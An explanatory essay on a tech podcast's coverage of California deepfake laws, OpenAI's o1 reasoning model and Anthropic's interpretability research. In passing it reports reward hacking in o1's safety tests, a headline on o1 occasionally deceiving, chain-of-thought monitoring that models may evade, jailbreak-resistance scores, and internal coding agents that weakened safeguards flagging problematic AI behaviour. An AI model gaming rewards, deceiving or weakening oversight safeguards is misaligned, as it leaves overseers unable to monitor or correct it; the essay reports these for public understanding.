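In the closing news roundup of the 4 October episode, the hosts discussed a different sort of deception, in which a US senator had joined a call with a "deepfake" of a former Ukrainian official. Rules on political ads and social media posts would do nothing about a private call like this, which can influence politics by fooling one powerful person rather than voters.

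Three days after the vote, Hard Fork turned to the election's effect on AI in *What Trump 2.0 Means for Tech + A.I. Made Me Basic* (2024). The hosts discussed how the new administration might affect the speed of AI progress, and also discussed Elon Musk, TikTok and antitrust cases.

### The deepfake laws in court

California's AB 2355 required political ads made with AI to carry a disclosure. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. AB 2839, the most aggressive of these election laws, banned people from distributing deceptively altered election material.

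The test case was a fake campaign video, shared by Musk, in which Kamala Harris seemed to call herself the "ultimate diversity hire". Fortune (2024) reported that when Newsom signed the laws in September, Musk accused him of making parody illegal. The video's creator sued the next day. On 2 October, two days before the Hard Fork episode, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839.

Mendez accepted that protecting elections matters, but wrote that the First Amendment also covers false speech, so the state had to use the least restrictive means available. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said 20 other states had laws built around labelling such ads. California's law was unusual in requiring a label as large as the biggest text in the ad. The ruling therefore criticized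 this law's design but left open whether a simpler labelling rule could survive.

Mendez ruled against both contested laws in August 2025. He struck down AB 2655 on 5 August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). On 29 August he barred the state from enforcing AB 2839, writing that it could not quash the problem "through censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Both laws were among the 18 bills that had looked like the practical half of California's AI policy in October 2024.

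### SB 53 and the subpoena

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it that September. It does not require third-party audits, but Wiener thinks that requirement could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

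Opponents of SB 1047 had warned about liability and jail. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that they objected to SB 53 over needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy", said Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group. The change in complaints suggests that SB 53 was a milder bill, and that Wiener could not have won over these critics in 2024 with a few more amendments.

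Calvin appeared on Hard Fork on 17 October 2025. In 2024 he had worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored SB 1047 along with other groups, including Encode, then called Encode Justice. According to the notes for the episode, *California Regulates A.I. Companions + OpenAI Investigates Its Critics* (2025), he discussed a subpoena and why he thought OpenAI was investigating him. The first segment covered a new package of California laws, including the country's first state law on AI companions.

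The episode's title states as fact that OpenAI was investigating its critics, while the description presents the motive as Calvin's opinion. The description is fairer, because a subpoena shows that a company wants someone's documents or testimony, but not whether it wants them for a lawsuit or to frighten him. Calvin had campaigned for a bill that OpenAI opposed, which gave him good reason to suspect intimidation but also meant he was not a neutral witness. The notes list no guest from OpenAI.

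## How did it explain reasoning models and safety research?

Eight days after OpenAI released o1, Hard Fork gave it the first of three segments in an hour-long episode. According to the notes for Hard Fork's *OpenAI's Reasoning Machine + Instagram Teen Changes + Amazon RTO Drama* (2024), the hosts discussed what the model was good at and how it "could accelerate the timeline for building superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The only guest was a Times reporter who discussed Amazon's office policy. The reading list in the notes has one item on o1, the Times's own launch story. The episode's tagline, "They should have just called it Strawberry. At least that's delicious", refers to the name OpenAI staff had used for the model.

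### How o1 works

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a text. By 2022, users had found that a model often did better on hard questions if they told it to think step by step. The steps a model writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) describes o1 as an extension of this prompting trick.

OpenAI trained the habit into the model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon an approach that wasn't working.

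OpenAI published little about how it rewarded o1. In 2023 it had trained a mathematics model by rewarding each correct step as well as the right answer, according to Metz (2024) in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*. The choice of what to reward matters for safety, because a model rewarded only for results may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances" of it in o1's safety tests.

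o1 improved when OpenAI trained it for longer, and also when it spent longer on each answer. The second finding was the bigger news. CSET (2024), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expected it to lead to heavy, continuous spending on running models, on top of the cost of training them. OpenAI's charts show accuracy climbing steadily on a logarithmic scale of computation, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation.

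Users couldn't read the raw reasoning. ChatGPT showed them a summary the model wrote, and developers paid for the reasoning text even though it was hidden from them. OpenAI suggested that developers allow about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for this hidden reasoning.

OpenAI defended hiding the chain of thought on safety grounds, saying its staff might one day read it for signs that a model was manipulating someone. That would work only if the company didn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, since the model might then learn to leave out the incriminating parts. OpenAI therefore left the text unpolished and kept it from customers. It also cited "competitive advantage", which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. He called the secrecy "a big step backwards" for developers. The safety argument is a good reason to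 leave the reasoning unpolished, and perhaps to keep it from the general public, but it doesn't explain why outside researchers couldn't see it.

OpenAI's plan also assumed that the chain of thought would be "faithful and legible". That assumption has become less secure. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

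### What the scores showed

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its best general model at the time. The percentages below are for a single attempt at each question.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong US high-school students | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics questions only | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
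| – biology questions only | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

Most of the numbers that made headlines are in the last column, but the model people could use that week was o1-preview, which got well under half the questions right on the mathematics exam. OpenAI had also run o1 with the maximum computation allowed per answer, so an ordinary user would not necessarily have seen the same results.

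The gains were largest in mathematics, physics and programming, where a long calculation helps, and small in biology and general knowledge. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, OpenAI's human testers preferred o1-preview for coding and data analysis but GPT-4o for personal writing. Jason Wei, who had worked on o1, admitted that even as a scientist he found it hard to think of questions that GPT-4o got wrong and o1 got right, and whose answers he could check himself.

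Outsiders were also impressed, with reservations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes a struggle to invent puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2024), compared working with o1 to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". o1 needed a lot of hints and didn't come up with the key ideas, but he thought earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent student.

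o1-preview was much harder to trick into breaking its rules than GPT-4o. On one test of these tricks, known as jailbreaks, it scored 0.84 out of 1, against 0.22 for GPT-4o. OpenAI credited this to teaching the model to reason about the rules. Better reasoning could also help someone with bad intentions. OpenAI judged that o1 posed a higher biological-weapons risk than its earlier models, though still low enough to release under its own policy.

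Hard Fork's notes mention none of these safety findings. But four days later another technology podcast released *They think they're building God* (2024), an episode whose reading list includes an article with a headline describing o1 as better at reasoning "and, occasionally, deceiving".

### More attempts or longer thought

Extra computation can improve a model's answers without further training. For example, if a model chooses correctly between two possible answers 60% of the time, the majority answer from five independent attempts will be right about 68% of the time. That is the sum of the chances of getting exactly three right answers (34.6%), four (25.9%) and five (7.8%).

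Majority voting can also lower accuracy. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, because voting reinforces whichever answer the model tends to give.

When OpenAI had o1 answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score on the mathematics exam rose from 74% to 83%. If every attempt at every question were independent and had a 74% chance of being right, voting would have raised the score close to 100%. The gain was smaller because questions differ in difficulty, and o1 kept making the same mistake on some of them. On the biology questions, voting lowered its score from 69.2% to 68.4%.

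Ranking the attempts worked better than taking the most common answer. When OpenAI used a second trained system to rank 1,000 attempts at each mathematics problem, the score reached 93%. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system wrote many programs for each problem and picked 50 to submit, scoring 213 points and placing around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 at random would have earned about 156 points.

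A longer chain of thought uses the extra computation on a single attempt, so later steps can build on earlier ones, whereas five separate attempts are independent of each other. The model can spot a contradiction and go back, but an early mistake that it misses can spoil everything after it. o1's main advance was improving this single chain, and OpenAI could then add voting on top.

The press sometimes blurred the difference between choosing among separate attempts and the long chain of thought OpenAI described. Metz, for example, wrote that the software considered "a number of related prompts" and summarized what seemed to be the best response. That description is closer to choosing among attempts.

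### Did o1 bring superintelligence closer?

The first big test of the claim came within months, when OpenAI announced o3, o1's successor, in December 2024. The model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. François Chollet, who designed the test to measure general intelligence, called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that the computation for o3's attempt at the puzzles cost about $346,000. It argues that o3 was not AGI because the puzzles suit a system that can try huge numbers of possible solutions, which many real problems don't allow.

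A harder version of the test gave the sceptics some support. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the released o3, at its medium setting, had scored 53% on the original puzzles and 3% on the new ones. The paper treats scores under 5% as little better than noise. Each puzzle in the evaluation sets had been solved by at least two people. But in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

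Puzzle scores are only indirect evidence about superintelligence. AI could lead there more directly by speeding up AI research, with each generation of models helping to build the next. OpenAI tried to measure this at its own labs in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures for work that researchers handed to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

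OpenAI put the agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. The Rundown AI reported in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They said people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that "humans are still central to AI development".

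METR, an independent evaluator, also found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

Later events have supported the claim in Hard Fork's notes. The hosts were discussing o1, which Tao compared to a mediocre student, and two years later its successors were doing a real share of the research at OpenAI. o1 doesn't account for all of that progress, because the insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra concerned pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. No one yet knows by how many years o1 shortened the wait for superintelligence.

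Some people at OpenAI now find the pace alarming. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that over one weekend in September 2026, the company described how AI was speeding up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

### Josh Batson and the Golden Gate Bridge

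A model's written reasoning may not show what it is doing, so researchers need some way to examine its internal workings. Hard Fork had covered one method on 31 May, nearly four months before its o1 episode, when Josh Batson of Anthropic explained an experiment that made Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The episode title described the experiment as "A Win for A.I. Interpretability".

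A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that engineers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron does but not why the combined arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. Looking at neurons one by one hadn't helped much, because a single neuron often responded to several seemingly unrelated things.

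Anthropic's answer was dictionary learning, a way of finding how a model represents concepts such as "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris", to take the examples in Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*. The researchers recorded Claude's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, as it processed text. They then trained a second, simpler network to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a very large collection, the dictionary:

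x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's activity at one moment. Each d is a fixed pattern, which researchers call a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. The researchers trained the second network to rebuild x accurately while keeping most f values at zero. They did not specify what the features should mean, and worked that out afterwards by looking at what made each one strong.

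The researchers found millions of features. According to a summary posted in the discussion of *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, the features responded to the same concept in different languages and in both text and images, and features for related concepts lay near each other. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, was close to features for other places in San Francisco and California.

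The researchers then held the bridge feature at many times its normal strength while Claude was answering. Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, and when someone asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

The joke showed that the bridge feature helped cause Claude's answers, because turning it up changed them. Seeing it become strong whenever the bridge came up wouldn't have been enough, since the feature might have been a by-product of processing with no effect on what Claude wrote. The demonstration was a very good choice for a general audience, who could grasp the result without the algebra. But a researcher who can turn up one concept may still not know how a model combines thousands of them to plan or deceive.

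### Back to single neurons

By late 2026 some researchers thought the field had stopped trying to interpret individual neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that older evidence had misled people, including himself. The most famous example of that evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In one early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.

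Anthropic published similar work on language models on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open model made by Meta was active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the Bible. Although these topics seem unrelated, the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

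Steering a model through its neurons could make the Golden Gate trick simpler. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, this worked about as well as methods that need extra training, and it didn't require building a second network. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than systems trained on labelled examples.

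The question isn't settled. Understanding each neuron is not much use if thousands of them matter at every word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, which suggests that bigger models give researchers far more to interpret.

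Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, built up from parts people could understand. The Golden Gate experiment was a success of that ambitious project. Over the past year, though, the team has shifted its priority to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and tracing the causes of incidents.

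### Interviews with the companies

Batson came on to explain his own employer's work, as Demis Hassabis and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind did that year. A listener could fairly worry that the show trusted the companies too readily. OpenAI had chosen o1's tests, run them, drawn the charts and kept the model's reasoning secret. But trusting OpenAI about how capable the models were did little harm, because anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could try o1-preview, and people with no stake in OpenAI, like Tao, soon published their own impressions. A listener who had dismissed the talk of superintelligence as marketing would have been less prepared for the next two years than one who believed it.

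Safety claims are different because outsiders usually can't check them. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself disclosed in an October 2026 incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Even METR, which Anthropic let in to study its research, could publish only part of what it saw. An interviewer has less access than METR had, and an executive who says that AGI is close is advertising the company as well as warning people. The best protection is a second guest who knows the field and doesn't work for the company, but the notes for the Batson and o1 episodes list no such guest.
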